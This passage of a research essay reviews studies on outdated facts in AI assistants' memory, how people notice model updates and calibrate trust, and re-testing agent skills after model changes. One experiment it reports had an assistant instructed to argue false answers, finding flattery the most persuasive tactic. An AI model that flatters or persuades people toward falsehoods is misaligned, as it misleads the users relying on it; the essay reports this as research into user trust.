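CIRCUIT took almost five years from its first enrolment to the clearance, which is longer than any pregnancy. A pregnant user can do a much quicker check herself, because her sensor already collects the readings. She and her clinic only have to judge them against the pregnancy range instead of the usual one. In CIRCUIT, according to Close Concerns' *Tandem’s Control-IQ+ becomes the first approved FDA-cleared AID system* (2026), median time in range rose from about 55 percent to nearly 70 percent within a week of starting Control-IQ, so a week or two of readings should show a large problem.

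She will also need to repeat the check more often. Suppose she normally reviews her settings every three months, and pregnancy makes harmful changes nine times as frequent, each doing four times as much harm per day. The best interval under the square-root formula then falls to a sixth of that, or about two weeks. These numbers are invented, but guidelines do recommend contact with a diabetes and antenatal team every one to two weeks.

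### Out-of-date facts in an assistant's memory

AI assistants with memory have a similar problem. They store facts about a user, such as her job, her illnesses or her partner's name, and use them in later conversations. If the electrician's AI assistant has stored that she works alone, it may leave payroll out of her tax checklist after she hires an apprentice.

*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents 400 scenarios in which a user's later remark implies, without stating, that an earlier fact is out of date. In one, a user who cycles to work every day mentions months later that he has broken his leg. The researchers buried both remarks in a long history of unrelated conversations and then asked three kinds of question. The first was whether the user still cycles to work. The second was a request for a maintenance plan for the bike he rides every day, which assumes he still rides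 it. The third was simply a request for a commuting plan for the week.

| System | Asked directly | Old fact taken for granted | Asked for a plan | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.5% | 22% | 63% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 59% | 4% | 31% | 31.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22% | 2% | 23% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 20% | 0% | 6% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini with CUPMem | 90% | 76.5% | 37.5% | 68.0% |

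Even the best ordinary model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, usually answered as if the old fact still held when a question assumed it, though it could mostly identify the fact as out of date when asked directly. Its accuracy on direct questions was 92 percent when the new remark concerned the same fact, such as a new lease in another city, but 69 percent when the change was indirect and the model had to infer the consequence, as with the leg and the bike. The effect of pregnancy on insulin dosing would also be indirect.

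Newer models have replaced these and may do better. Some of the test's answers are also debatable. In one scenario, the user finds a bark scorpion in a boot during dry heat, and the model is supposed to conclude that the user no longer lives in Portland. But the user might be on holiday, so a sensible assistant would ask.

Adding a separate memory program didn't reliably help. Chao and colleagues examined LightMem, the best of the five existing programs they tried. When it stored a new remark, it found the matching old fact in 60.5 percent of cases, but flagged only 3.3 percent of those old facts for updating. Otherwise, both versions stayed in memory. When a question assumed the old fact was still true, the assistant answered wrongly 99 percent of the time, even though it had retrieved the new remark.

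When CUPMem, the researchers' own prototype, stores a new remark, it identifies which older facts the remark affects and marks them as out of date. This made a weak model far better at rejecting false assumptions, but the model still produced a suitable plan only 37.5 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for Gemini.

Putting dates on stored facts is a simpler remedy. *Stale, Misattributed, or Late* (2026) tests an instruction to use the most recent value when two dated lines disagree about the same thing. This instruction would help when a meeting has moved to another room, but not with the broken leg, because no later line mentions cycling.

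Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, describe a program that records which memories depend on which. If a user moves from Sydney to San Francisco, the program replaces the address and flags the restaurant tips and commuting assumptions that relied on it. It keeps the old records because the user may later ask where she used to live. The program made 3 errors on 300 test questions, compared with 11 when it did not flag dependent memories, though the difference could be due to chance. People had supplied the links between memories in advance, so the test did not cover the harder task of working out that an address affects a commute, or that a pregnancy affects an insulin target.

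A system must also respond correctly to the changes it detects. *MemShift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four open-weight models on values that an assistant works out from a person's records, such as a list of important contacts. It scored separately whether the memory detected that a value had changed and whether it then updated the value correctly. Detection helped only to the extent that the update was correct. The models recalculated few of the values correctly by themselves, but did much better when they wrote small programs to do the calculation. An insulin system has the same limitation if its user knows she is pregnant but can't set the glucose target low enough.

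### Who can see that something has changed

The maker of an insulin system knows the assumptions built into its algorithm, but can't know that a particular user is pregnant. Even a user who knows she is pregnant may not realize that the algorithm's target no longer suits her. The system might detect a sign of pregnancy in rising insulin use, though an infection can also raise it. For the first few weeks, even the user doesn't know she is pregnant. Women typically started automated dosing at about 12 weeks of pregnancy in AiDAPT and about 10 weeks in CRISTAL, so these trials provide little evidence about early pregnancy.

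Diabetes care deals with this better than most fields because a clinic knows about both the patient and the device. Users can also learn which changes matter from the device's approved uses, which name pregnancy, age limits and suitable sensors. The electrician perhaps sees her accountant only once a year, and she has no list of the changes that should make her check her assistant again. The assistant's provider could supply a list, or have the assistant confirm an old fact before giving advice that depends on it. Until then, her best course is probably to tell the assistant about changes directly and to ask what it assumes about her before an important question. Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised an outdated fact about 80 percent of the time when asked directly, but only 22 percent of the time when the question relied on the fact still being true.

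## Experiments on whether people notice that an AI has changed

A woman who uses an insulin pump will soon know if she becomes pregnant, even if the pump doesn't detect it. But when an AI system itself changes, users often have to discover this for themselves. Researchers have tested how well users notice such changes, and whether they then increase or reduce their reliance on the system as they should.

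### A more accurate AI and a worse result

An update can make users' results worse even when it makes the AI more accurate. In *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019), participants played factory workers who decided whether objects were defective. For each object, they could accept an AI's recommendation or work out the answer themselves, which was safe but earned nothing. Accepting a wrong recommendation cost far more than accepting a right one earned. The AI's errors depended on visible features of the objects, so participants could learn when to trust it. Partway through, the researchers replaced it with a more accurate AI. When the new AI made errors on the kinds of objects that the old one had judged correctly, participants' results got worse, because they had learned to accept recommendations on those objects.

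An invented example with ten cases shows how this happens. Accepting a right answer earns 1 point, accepting a wrong one costs 4, and working out the answer earns nothing. The old AI gets cases 1 to 8 right and cases 9 and 10 wrong. Its user has learned this, so she accepts the first eight answers and works out the last two herself. Two possible updates each raise the AI's accuracy to 90 percent:

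| Version | Cases it gets wrong | Accuracy | Compatibility score | Points with the user's old habits | Points once she has relearned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 9 and 10 | 80% | – | 8 | 8 |
| Update A | 1 | 90% | 0.875 | 3 | 9 |
| Update B | 10 | 90% | 1 | 8 | 9 |

Under update A, case 1 is a negative flip. The user accepts the answer as she always has and loses 4 points. She also gains nothing from the AI's improvement on cases 9 and 10, since she still does those herself. An accuracy test can't tell the two updates apart, but the compatibility score that Bansal and colleagues introduced can:

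compatibility = cases that both versions get right / cases that the old version got right

Update A keeps seven of the old version's eight right answers, so it scores 0.875. On the US medical licensing questions that GPT-4 answered in March and June 2023, the score would have been between about 0.91 and 0.95.

Bansal and colleagues found that ordinary retraining did not produce compatible updates on three high-stakes classification tasks. They proposed adding a penalty to the quantity that training tries to minimise:

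training loss = error on all cases + λ × error on cases the old version got right

The developer chooses λ. If each wrong answer counts as 1, update A has a loss of 1 + λ and update B a loss of 1, so training selects B. The old version has a loss of 2. If B weren't achievable and λ were greater than 1, update A would have a higher loss than the old version, so training would keep the old version. The paper's full title refers to this tradeoff between performance and compatibility. Bansal and colleagues report that the penalty made it possible to get updates that were both accurate and more compatible.

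The score counts every case the old version got right as one the user had come to trust. But a negative flip does no harm if the electrician never asks that question or always checks the answer. She would want the score on the questions she asks often and no longer checks, and only she could list those questions.

### Noticing the change

Participants in the factory experiment could learn a simple pattern of errors, but real changes are often much harder to see. Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2023), in *What Lies Beneath?*, asked people to identify the subjects of historical photographs with face recognition software. Each participant did eight searches, and the software randomly picked one of two face recognition models for each search. Nobody told the participants which one. After each search, they rated the model's accuracy and how similar it seemed to the model used in the previous search.

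These conditions made a change much easier to notice than it would be in ordinary use. The researchers asked about a change after every search, and the screen showed how long each search had taken and how many results it had returned. Even so, the abstract of a later version of *What Lies Beneath?* reports "challenges in noticing AI model updates". The researchers also had ten regular users of a Civil War photograph site keep diaries for two weeks while switching between an old model and a new one. The abstract says that updates led users to form divergent folk theories, their own explanations of how the models worked. Users presumably invent a reason when they can't see why a system's answers have changed.

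In experiments reported in *Watch Out for Updates*, Wang and Yin (2023) had an AI advise people on whether mushrooms were poisonous or whether borrowers would default on loans. Halfway through, the researchers updated the AI's explanations but gave every group the same recommendations. Participants noticed that the explanations had changed, but there was no reliable evidence that this affected how often they followed the advice. In the loan task, where they had some knowledge of their own, they reported more trust in the AI when the new explanations fitted what they already believed and less when they didn't, partly because they thought its accuracy had changed. An update that only makes explanations more plausible could raise users' stated trust without giving them better advice.

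### Whether people go on trusting a worse AI

Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) write in *Assessing Policy Updates* that users often maintain their trust even when an update reduces performance, but the reference they give doesn't support this claim because the paper seems not to exist. They cite "Effect of model updates on user trust in AI systems" and place it on pages 379 to 390 of the proceedings of the 2020 Intelligent User Interfaces conference. The computer science bibliography dblp lists no such paper in those proceedings (*25th IUI 2020*, 2020), and a study of how people read charts takes up most of those pages. No paper with that title seems to have appeared elsewhere.

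The closest experimental result comes from Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*. They showed 153 people three rounds of 30 photographs in which a supposed AI had drawn boxes around human faces. For some participants, its accuracy fell from 90 percent to 80 and then 70. For others, it rose by the same steps or stayed at 80 percent. Participants who saw the decline noticed it, and rated the change in accuracy more negatively than those who saw constant accuracy. But the researchers detected no significant effect of the change on trust at the end.

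This is weak evidence that people trust too much after a decline. Every group saw 18 errors in 90 photographs, so someone who rated the AI on the whole session had no reason to rate it differently from people in the other groups. With about 50 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a modest difference. Still, a person deciding whether to rely on the AI for the next photograph should have trusted it less after a round at 70 percent accuracy than after one at 90 percent.

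Honeycutt and colleagues also had about half of the participants correct the AI's errors by redrawing the boxes. These participants trusted the AI less and thought it less accurate than the others did, whether or not it was improving. The researchers suspect that correcting the errors made them easier to remember. If so, someone who has just checked an assistant's answers may underestimate it, and a count of the errors would be a better guide than her impression.

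### Learning the right answer afterwards

An AI's record can guide people only if they find out whether its answers were right. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested how much this matters. Participants answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them with an assistant. The researchers told the assistant which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, it was always right, right half the time or always wrong, depending on the group. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, and others never did.

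The table gives the share who switched to the adviser's answer in the fifth conversation:

| Experiment | Correct answers shown? | Adviser had been always right | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (123 people) | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 (128 people) | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3, conversations (106 people) | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3, conversations (97 people) | No | 38% | – | 48% |
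| 4, AI adviser | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4, human adviser | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

Without feedback, an assistant that had been wrong four times in a row was not significantly less persuasive than one that had been right four times. Trust also started high. With feedback, people mostly lost trust in bad assistants, and without it, their reliance generally stayed where it began. Jones and colleagues had instead expected people to be wary at first and to defer only once the assistant had proved itself.

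The third experiment comes closest to a silent update. On the final question, the assistant always argued for the wrong answer. The question was the one each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95 percent on average. For people whose assistant had been right until then, the change came without warning. Of those who had seen it proved right four times, 67 percent gave up their correct answer, compared with 38 percent of those who had received no feedback. So although feedback protected people against an assistant that had been wrong all along, it made them more vulnerable to one that had just become wrong. A good track record has this effect because it is meant to let people stop questioning the adviser.

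These numbers probably overstate the danger from honest errors, because the researchers instructed the assistant to persuade people of falsehoods. Its arguments accounted for much of its influence. In a separate group that received feedback but saw only a one-line statement of the supposed answer, 25 percent followed a previously reliable assistant and 6 percent followed an unreliable one. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success, which is consistent with how OpenAI's users behaved in April 2025.

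Without feedback, most people seem to reject an adviser's clear mistakes but keep relying on the adviser. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, participants who never saw the correct answers accepted 81 percent of the assistant's true claims that contradicted them but only 48 percent of its false ones. So they recognised some errors, presumably the clearer ones, but they didn't conclude that the assistant was unreliable, or at least didn't act on that conclusion in the last conversation.

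Other experiments found that trust can fall quickly. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023) reports that as few as five confident but wrong predictions lowered people's trust over many later interactions and made the human and the AI less effective together. According to *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021), trust generally rose as people saw that an AI was accurate, but fell on the next task after its advice misled them, and their own performance then suffered. The conflict with Honeycutt and colleagues' findings may come partly from what each study measured. A questionnaire at the end averages over a whole session, whereas a decision made straight after an error reflects that error most strongly.

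### How far beliefs move

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) measured how much people change their estimate of an AI's accuracy after each right or wrong answer. In the experiment, 240 people used a simulated AI for 30 decisions each, ten on grammar, ten on travel planning and ten on questions about images. After each decision, participants saw whether the AI had been correct and then estimated, from 0 to 100, how likely it was to be correct in future.

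The researchers compared these estimates with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence. In their version, a person who starts with an estimate p, and then sees c correct answers and f false ones, should arrive at:

new estimate = (S × p + c) / (S + c + f)

S is the weight of the starting estimate, expressed as a number of imaginary earlier answers. Someone who starts at 80 percent with S = 10 should lower their estimate to 8/11, or about 73 percent, after one error, and raise it to 9/11, or about 82 percent, after one correct answer. On average, participants changed their estimates in the right direction but only by about half as much as the formula required.

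That average combines two kinds of response. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026), a reanalysis of the data by the same researchers, found that 67.3 percent of the estimates didn't change at all after feedback, while those that did moved about 95 percent as far as Bayes' rule required. This doesn't show that people learn in sudden jumps, because under Bayes' rule one more correct answer from a trusted AI should raise an estimate by only a point or two, and many people wouldn't bother to move a slider that far. The gap between the outcome and a person's previous estimate helped to predict whether she would revise it. Someone who thinks an AI is 90 percent reliable will be much more surprised by an error than by a correct answer, so she will probably react mainly to errors.

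The formula was a fair standard in this experiment because the AI's accuracy was fixed within each task. It is a bad guide after an update because it gives old answers the same weight as new ones. Suppose the electrician starts at 90 percent with S = 10 and then sees 100 answers, of which 90 are right. An update cuts the assistant's accuracy to 60 percent, and 12 of the next 20 answers are right. The formula now gives (9 + 90 + 12)/130, or about 85 percent. If she had discarded the 100 old answers when the update happened and returned to her starting estimate, she would now have (9 + 12)/30, or 70 percent, which is much closer to the true 60 percent. A perfectly logical user who doesn't know about the update will stay overconfident for a long time, and a longer good record will prolong the overconfidence. Knowing the date a system changed would therefore help her a lot.

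### Trust carried from one task to another

Biswas and colleagues also found that people carry some of their confidence over to a new task. Each 10 points of extra confidence at the end of one task predicted 3 to 4 points more at the start of the next. If this held for the electrician, and a good year of bookkeeping raised her confidence in the assistant by 20 points, she would also be 6 to 8 points more confident in its first answers on payroll, even though she has no evidence of how well it handles payroll.

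According to *Belief Updating and Delegation*, a rational user would reset her beliefs about an AI for each new task. That seems too strict, because the same model does all the tasks, and one that does poorly on grammar may well do poorly on travel too. A little carry-over is sensible, but too much is risky. In the study, the AI's accuracy differed from task to task, and people could learn its accuracy on a new task only by seeing results.

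Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves found a similar effect when people had no feedback (*Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise*, 2024). Their 300 participants judged whether an AI had correctly identified shapes or animals. Some items were familiar, such as cats and circles, and others were obscure or invented, so participants could spot the AI's errors only on the familiar ones. When the AI began to misidentify familiar items, participants also relied on it less for the unfamiliar ones.

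This is an easy and fairly sensible way to check an adviser. The electrician could ask the assistant about wiring, which she knows, and trust it less on tax if it gets the wiring wrong. But a correct answer about wiring is poor evidence about tax, because an update can improve one and worsen the other, as in Bansal's negative flips. People can also make finer distinctions. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* reports that when an AI was overconfident on only one type of input, people lost trust in it for that type.

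### Announcements and demonstrations

If the date of an update is useful, telling people about updates should help. Pareek and colleagues tested this with a simple notice. Their AI was accurate at first, then inaccurate, then accurate again. Before the last phase, the AI apologised to one group of participants, denied being at fault to a second, and promised a third that it would do better. A fourth group read that the AI's underlying model had been updated, and a control group got no message. The AI was equally accurate for everyone, so any difference in trust came from the messages.

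The update notice was the most effective message. It raised trust above its level at the start of the experiment, before the AI's run of errors. The apology came next, then the promise and no message, with the denial last. The AI had improved since its errors, but it was no better than at the start, and participants couldn't confirm the improvement on unfamiliar items. They seem to have taken "updated" to mean "improved". A user who reads a notice that way will keep relying on the AI's old record and trust it even more than that record supports, which is the opposite of what the arithmetic supports.

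A warning that updates can do harm may not be enough to correct this. Solomon and colleagues had 280 people train an agent, a program that moved around a grid collecting coloured balls and avoiding lava. In each of five rounds, participants corrected the agent's moves, and the researchers then offered an updated agent chosen to fit those corrections. They told participants explicitly that an update could improve or degrade performance. Three groups watched the old and new agents side by side and could reject the update:

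- one group saw them on the same board on which they had given corrections
- one saw them on a board picked at random
- one saw them on the board where the two agents' scores differed most

A control group got only a text notice and had to take every update.

The choice of board mattered most when the update was harmful, as judged by the average score over 18 boards. People who saw the most revealing board correctly rejected harmful updates 72.7 percent of the time, while those who saw the original board did so 42.0 percent of the time, which is worse than chance. An update chosen to fit their corrections on the original board could easily do better there and worse elsewhere, so their mistakes weren't purely due to gullibility. Someone who complains about an error and then tests the new version only on the same question runs the same risk.

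Of the interventions in these experiments, this demonstration has the strongest evidence of having improved people's decisions as well as their opinions. Participants who saw the most revealing boards ended up with agents that scored 9.77 on average, compared with 9.02 for random boards and 8.11 for the control group. The comparison with random boards is fairer, because the control group couldn't refuse bad updates. In the revealing-board group, but not in the others, people who let the agent play for a cash bonus had better agents than people who chose to play themselves. Yet the revealing-board group was no more satisfied with the demonstrations than the other groups, and it gave lower ratings than the original-board group for how well the demonstrations showed the effect of participants' corrections.

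The method has a practical weakness. To find the board where the agents differed most, the researchers' program had to score both agents on every candidate board. A provider who can do that for a real product already knows where the new version is worse and could tell users directly. Nobody has a complete scoring rule for a chat assistant, but a provider could still run the old and new versions on a customer's past questions and show her the pairs of answers that differ most, so that she could judge them herself. This would take her a few minutes, and she would probably learn more from it than from a notice that the model had been updated.

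Feedback on correctness also changed people's decisions, sometimes for the worse. In the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, a consistently wrong assistant talked 48 percent of people out of a correct answer without feedback and 21 percent with it. But the assistant that had been right until then talked a larger share of people out of a correct answer when they had feedback. Combining feedback on past answers with a warning at the time of a change might work better than either alone, but none of these experiments tested that.

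### Short tasks and long reliance

The experiments are much shorter than the periods of reliance they are meant to explain. Participants spent about 14 minutes on the task in the study by Honeycutt and colleagues and about 25 minutes on the one by Solomon and colleagues. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, conversations lasted 1.2 minutes on average. The longest study in this section, the diary study, lasted two weeks and had ten participants.

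In one respect, these experiments probably make people look more alert than they are, because participants knew that someone was studying their judgement and often had to rate the AI after every round. An experienced user with what Nguyen calls an unquestioning attitude doesn't ask herself whether the model has changed. Four correct answers are also unlikely to produce as much trust as a year of them, yet four were enough to help persuade two-thirds of participants to abandon something they were nearly sure of.

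In another respect, the experiments underrate people's ability to notice changes. A student who discusses a physics puzzle for a minute has no detailed sense of how the assistant normally behaves. Programmers who used Claude Code all day had that sense, and in 2025 and 2026 they reported faults that Anthropic's own tests had missed. They also got almost immediate feedback, because broken code fails when it runs. The electrician is more like the participants who never saw the correct answers, since a wrong deduction may go undiscovered for a year.

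Providers are best placed to run a longer experiment because they already A/B test new versions. If they also measured whether users' final answers were right, and whether users relied less on the new version where it had become worse, they would learn how real users respond to a real update after months of use.

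## Re-testing an agent's stored skills after a model change

Re-testing everything after every AI update can waste money and replace a correct verdict with a wrong one. A cautious company might do it because people often fail to notice that an AI has changed. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026) ran into both problems when they re-tested an AI agent's stored skills in *Visual Skill Recertification Across Model Changes*.

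A skill is a saved procedure that an agent can reuse. *SkillBuffBench* (Dong, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a folder with a short description, a set of instructions and sometimes scripts or reference files. The harness shows the model the descriptions of all installed skills, and the model opens a skill when it seems relevant. The paper cites an earlier benchmark of 87 tasks, in which hand-picked skills raised the average score by 16.6 percentage points but lowered the score on 13 tasks.

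A skill is useful only if the model uses it, can follow it and couldn't do as well without it. Models differ on all three. In *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026), the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b retrieved six or seven skills per prompt, while GPT-6 Sol retrieved about one for every two prompts. *A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale* (2026), which covers 500 real skills, reports that models vary widely in how closely they follow a skill's instructions.

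### Skills for finding a button

Zhang and colleagues studied skills that help an agent decide where to look on a screen before clicking. Without a skill, the model sees the whole screenshot, shrunk to at most 1,024 pixels on its longer side, and clicks directly. This shrinks a typical button on the large screens that professionals use to about 8 pixels high. With a skill, the model first picks a promising region and then clicks on an enlarged view of it. For example, one skill zooms in on the model's first guess, and another has the model pick a quarter of the screen, up to three times in a row.

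Zooming makes small buttons easier to see, but if the enlarged view leaves out the right button, the model is very unlikely to click it. A skill also takes two to four requests to the model per task, while a direct click takes one. After a model change, the agent's owner has to decide whether to keep each skill or suspend it and let the model click directly. Zhang and colleagues kept a skill if the model was at least as accurate on a set of test tasks with the skill as without it.

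### Full re-testing, replay and correction

The thorough way to decide is to run the new model on every test task, with and without the skill. Replay takes fewer requests, only one per task. The owner stores the enlarged views that the old model chose, shows them to the new model and asks only for the final click. The weakness of replay is that the new model might have chosen to enlarge different areas.

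A few fresh runs of the whole skill can correct for this. Zhang and colleagues first sorted the tasks into groups, according to whether the replayed click agreed with the new model's direct click and whether it had moved away from the old model's click. They then ran the whole skill on some tasks from each group and measured how much better or worse it did than replay. The estimate is:

skill's gain = accuracy on replay + average correction − accuracy of direct clicks

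The average correction weights each group by its share of all the tasks.

In an invented example, a skill takes three requests per task and its owner has 100 test tasks. The new model gets 80 right by clicking directly and 76 right on replay. Based on replay alone, the skill's gain is −4 points, and the owner would suspend it. The replayed and direct clicks agree on 80 tasks and disagree on 20, and the owner runs the whole skill on ten tasks from each group. The fresh runs do no better than replay on the ten tasks where the clicks agree. On the other ten, the fresh runs get 6 right and replay got 3, a difference of 30 points. Since the clicks disagree on a fifth of all the tasks, the correction is 6 points, which raises the estimated gain to +2, and the owner keeps the skill.

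This takes 260 requests instead of the 400 needed for a full re-test. But the verdict depends on very few tasks. If the fresh runs had got 4 of the 10 right instead of 6, the estimate would have been −2 and the owner would have suspended the skill.

### Whether the verdicts changed

The study used three Claude models, Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, in order of size. It covered two changes, from Haiku to Sonnet and from Sonnet to Opus. Zhang and colleagues fixed their verdicts using one set of applications, then scored them on others that they had held back. The tasks came from two benchmarks, ScreenSpot-Pro, which mostly covers professional software on large screens, and UI-Vision, which covers open-source programs. On the held-back applications, the skills changed accuracy by the following number of points:

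| Skill | ScreenSpot-Pro, Sonnet | ScreenSpot-Pro, Opus | UI-Vision, Sonnet | UI-Vision, Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoom on first guess | +10.4 | +15.6 | −5.6 | −2.8 |
| Pick a quarter, repeatedly | +11.5 | +14.6 | −7.6 | −0.7 |
| Zoom, plus a small view of the whole screen | +11.5 | +12.5 | −5.6 | 0.0 |
| Compare two regions | +14.6 | +15.6 | −10.4 | −6.2 |
| Version of ZoomClick, a published method | +17.7 | +16.7 | −5.6 | −0.7 |

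Every skill helped both models on ScreenSpot-Pro, but none helped either model on UI-Vision. After shrinking, buttons in UI-Vision were about twice as large as those in ScreenSpot-Pro, and the models already clicked correctly on 83 to 84 percent of tasks. These differences plausibly left less for zooming to improve, but Zhang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

No skill detectably switched between helpful and harmful when the model changed. The next table shows how accurate an agent would have been under each way of deciding. It leaves out the ZoomClick skill, which Zhang and colleagues scored separately. The rows with fresh runs on a quarter of the tasks are averages over 10,000 random choices of that quarter.

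| How the owner decides | Requests per skill, UI-Vision | UI-Vision, Haiku to Sonnet | UI-Vision, Sonnet to Opus | ScreenSpot-Pro, Haiku to Sonnet | ScreenSpot-Pro, Sonnet to Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry over the old verdicts | 0 | 83.3% | 81.8% | 85.9% | 90.6% |
| Replay only | 192 | 83.3% | 83.3% | 85.9% | 90.6% |
| Fresh runs on a quarter of tasks | about 160 | 79.2% | 82.4% | 85.3% | 89.5% |
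| Replay corrected by those fresh runs | about 257 | 80.5% | 82.8% | 85.6% | 89.1% |
| Full re-test | about 353 | 79.3% | 83.2% | 85.9% | 90.6% |
| Best possible verdicts | – | 83.3% | 84.0% | 85.9% | 90.6% |

Replaying the old verdicts required no new tests, and in three of the four settings no other verdicts could have been better. Correcting replay never beat replay alone. Corrected replay did beat two other correction methods in comparisons that Zhang and colleagues had planned in advance, but that advantage was no longer distinguishable from zero once they accounted for chance in their selection of applications.

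A full re-test did worse than no re-test when Sonnet replaced Haiku on UI-Vision. On the 96 test tasks, zooming on the first guess gained Sonnet one task and comparing two regions made no difference overall, so the rule kept both skills. On the held-back applications, the skills lowered Sonnet's score by 5.6 and 10.4 points. When Opus replaced Sonnet, the decisions to keep these skills became the old verdicts, and they account for the one setting in which the old verdicts fell short. They had been wrong for Sonnet too, so the change to Opus hadn't made them stale.

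A stricter rule, requiring a gain of at least two points to keep a skill, would have prevented this. The old verdicts would then have matched the best possible score in all four settings, and a full re-test would have matched it in three. But Zhang and colleagues tried this rule only after seeing the results, and it made a noisier method, fresh runs on a quarter of the tasks, up to 3.2 points worse on ScreenSpot-Pro. Still, a skill that takes two to four times as many requests should probably be kept only if it improves the score by a clear margin.

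### When replay misleads

On 71 to 89 percent of tasks, the replayed click was close to both the new model's direct click and the old model's click. On these tasks, replay scored within 2 points of the full skill on average, though the gap for individual skills was as large as 8 points.

Replay did badly on the 4 to 18 percent of tasks where the old model's enlarged views had all missed the target. The new model got at most 9 percent of these tasks right on replay, but 21 to 45 percent when it chose its own views. Replay therefore tends to undervalue a skill when the new model is better at choosing where to look. This bias happened to help on UI-Vision, where it led to the suspension of a skill that harmed Opus, but it could equally have led to the suspension of one that had become useful.

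After a move to a smaller model, replay would probably err in the other direction, because the smaller model would read views that a better model had chosen. Haiku's accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro rose by 21 to 38 points when it used Sonnet's views instead of clicking directly. An owner who relied on the replay result could keep a skill that Haiku runs badly by itself. *Evolving to Match Capabilities* (2026) describes the same mismatch for skills in general, where a weak model carries out a strong model's procedure poorly.

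### How much this proves

The study can't show that re-testing is unnecessary, because it contained no reversals for re-testing to catch. When no verdict needs to change, a comparison will favour the methods that change the fewest. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and do not recommend replay as a general rule.

Finding no reversals is also fairly weak evidence that they are rare. There were 20 comparisons on the test tasks and ten on the held-back applications. Even if the 20 had been independent, which they weren't, finding no reversals would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 14 percent. Zhang and colleagues also counted a reversal only if the skill's effect was clearly different from zero under both models, a definition they chose after seeing the results. UI-Vision had too few held-back tasks to reliably detect effects smaller than about 4 to 8 points, depending on the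 skill.

All three models came from one provider and one generation, both changes were to a larger model, and the harness stayed the same. The study did not test replacing a model with its successor, as an ordinary update does, or moving to another provider.

An agent's behavior can also change while the verdict on a skill stays the same. When Opus replaced Sonnet, the outcome changed on up to 17 percent of the held-back tasks for a single skill, and some of those tasks went from success to failure. Some of this was chance, since two runs of the same model with the same setup differed on up to 10 percent.

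### Studies in which skills' value reversed

Zhang and colleagues cite several studies as reasons to expect reversals. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence in *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility*. They ran the same skills on 87 tasks with three models in each of three harnesses. On 32 of the tasks, the skills raised the pass rate in at least one of the nine model-harness combinations and lowered it in another.

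In one exam-scheduling task, the skills recommended integer programming, a demanding method. DeepSeek-V4-Flash passed all three attempts without the skills and ran out of time on all three with them. In one failed attempt, it set up the problem wrongly, fixed that, and then spent the rest of its time debugging. GPT-5.5 passed all three attempts with the same skills in the same harness. In one of these, its solver stopped early, but the model switched to a simpler method that the task allowed.

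Luck probably explains many of the other reversals, because Cheng and colleagues ran each task only three times with the skills and three times without. Suppose a skill has no effect on a task that every combination passes half the time. Chance alone would still produce at least one gain and one loss among the nine combinations about 95 percent of the time. The averages are more reliable, and they rose in all nine combinations, by 4.6 to 19.5 points. An owner who kept the whole set of skills would have had a higher average score in every combination, but the agent might still have done worse on a task that mattered.

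In *Not All Skills Help*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) switched skills on and off at random across 15 tasks and found that the same skill could help on one task and hurt on another. One skill was an instruction for the agent to check that names in a note matched its contacts before requesting money. It raised the success rate by 50 points on a task about shared expenses and lowered it by 67 points on a task involving a single app. Its average effect was close to zero, so an overall test would have missed both the gain and the loss.

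These single-task figures are very noisy, since each skill was on in only about five of the 12 trials. Wang and colleagues got better evidence when they used the figures to choose skills for new tasks. Switching off the skills predicted to do harm raised GPT-5.1's success rate by 7.5 points, while switching off the most promising ones lowered it. They also measured the effects separately for each model, but each model had its own library of skills, so this doesn't show that the same skill helps one model and harms another.

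A skill can also lose its value without becoming harmful. Kevin, Raghavan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Skills, Not Just Agents*, tested 58 skills in use at NVIDIA and elsewhere, and found that the skills improved the agent's overall score in 689 of 947 cases and lowered it in 87. When they tried several models in one harness, the skills added less with GPT-5.5 because it already did well without them. The researchers recommend scheduled re-tests after model updates but reserve full tests for new releases, risky skills and reviewer requests. Testing 100 skills with three agents on ten tasks each, with and without the skill, would take 6,000 runs.

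### A new model or a new task

In Zhang and colleagues' results, changing the task altered a skill's effect more than changing the model did. The effect differed by 12 to 25 points between the two benchmarks when the model stayed the same, but by at most 7 points between Sonnet and Opus on the same benchmark. An owner who had tested a skill on ScreenSpot-Pro would have been wrong to rely on it for UI-Vision with either model.

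This supports re-testing a skill whenever it moves to a new kind of task, even if the model is the same. Wang and colleagues' results, from quite different skills, also support this. But the design of Zhang and colleagues' study partly explains the size of the contrast. They made ScreenSpot-Pro a main benchmark after early tests showed the skills doing harm on UI-Vision, because they wanted a setting in which skills help. They also used two very different sets of tasks but two closely related models.

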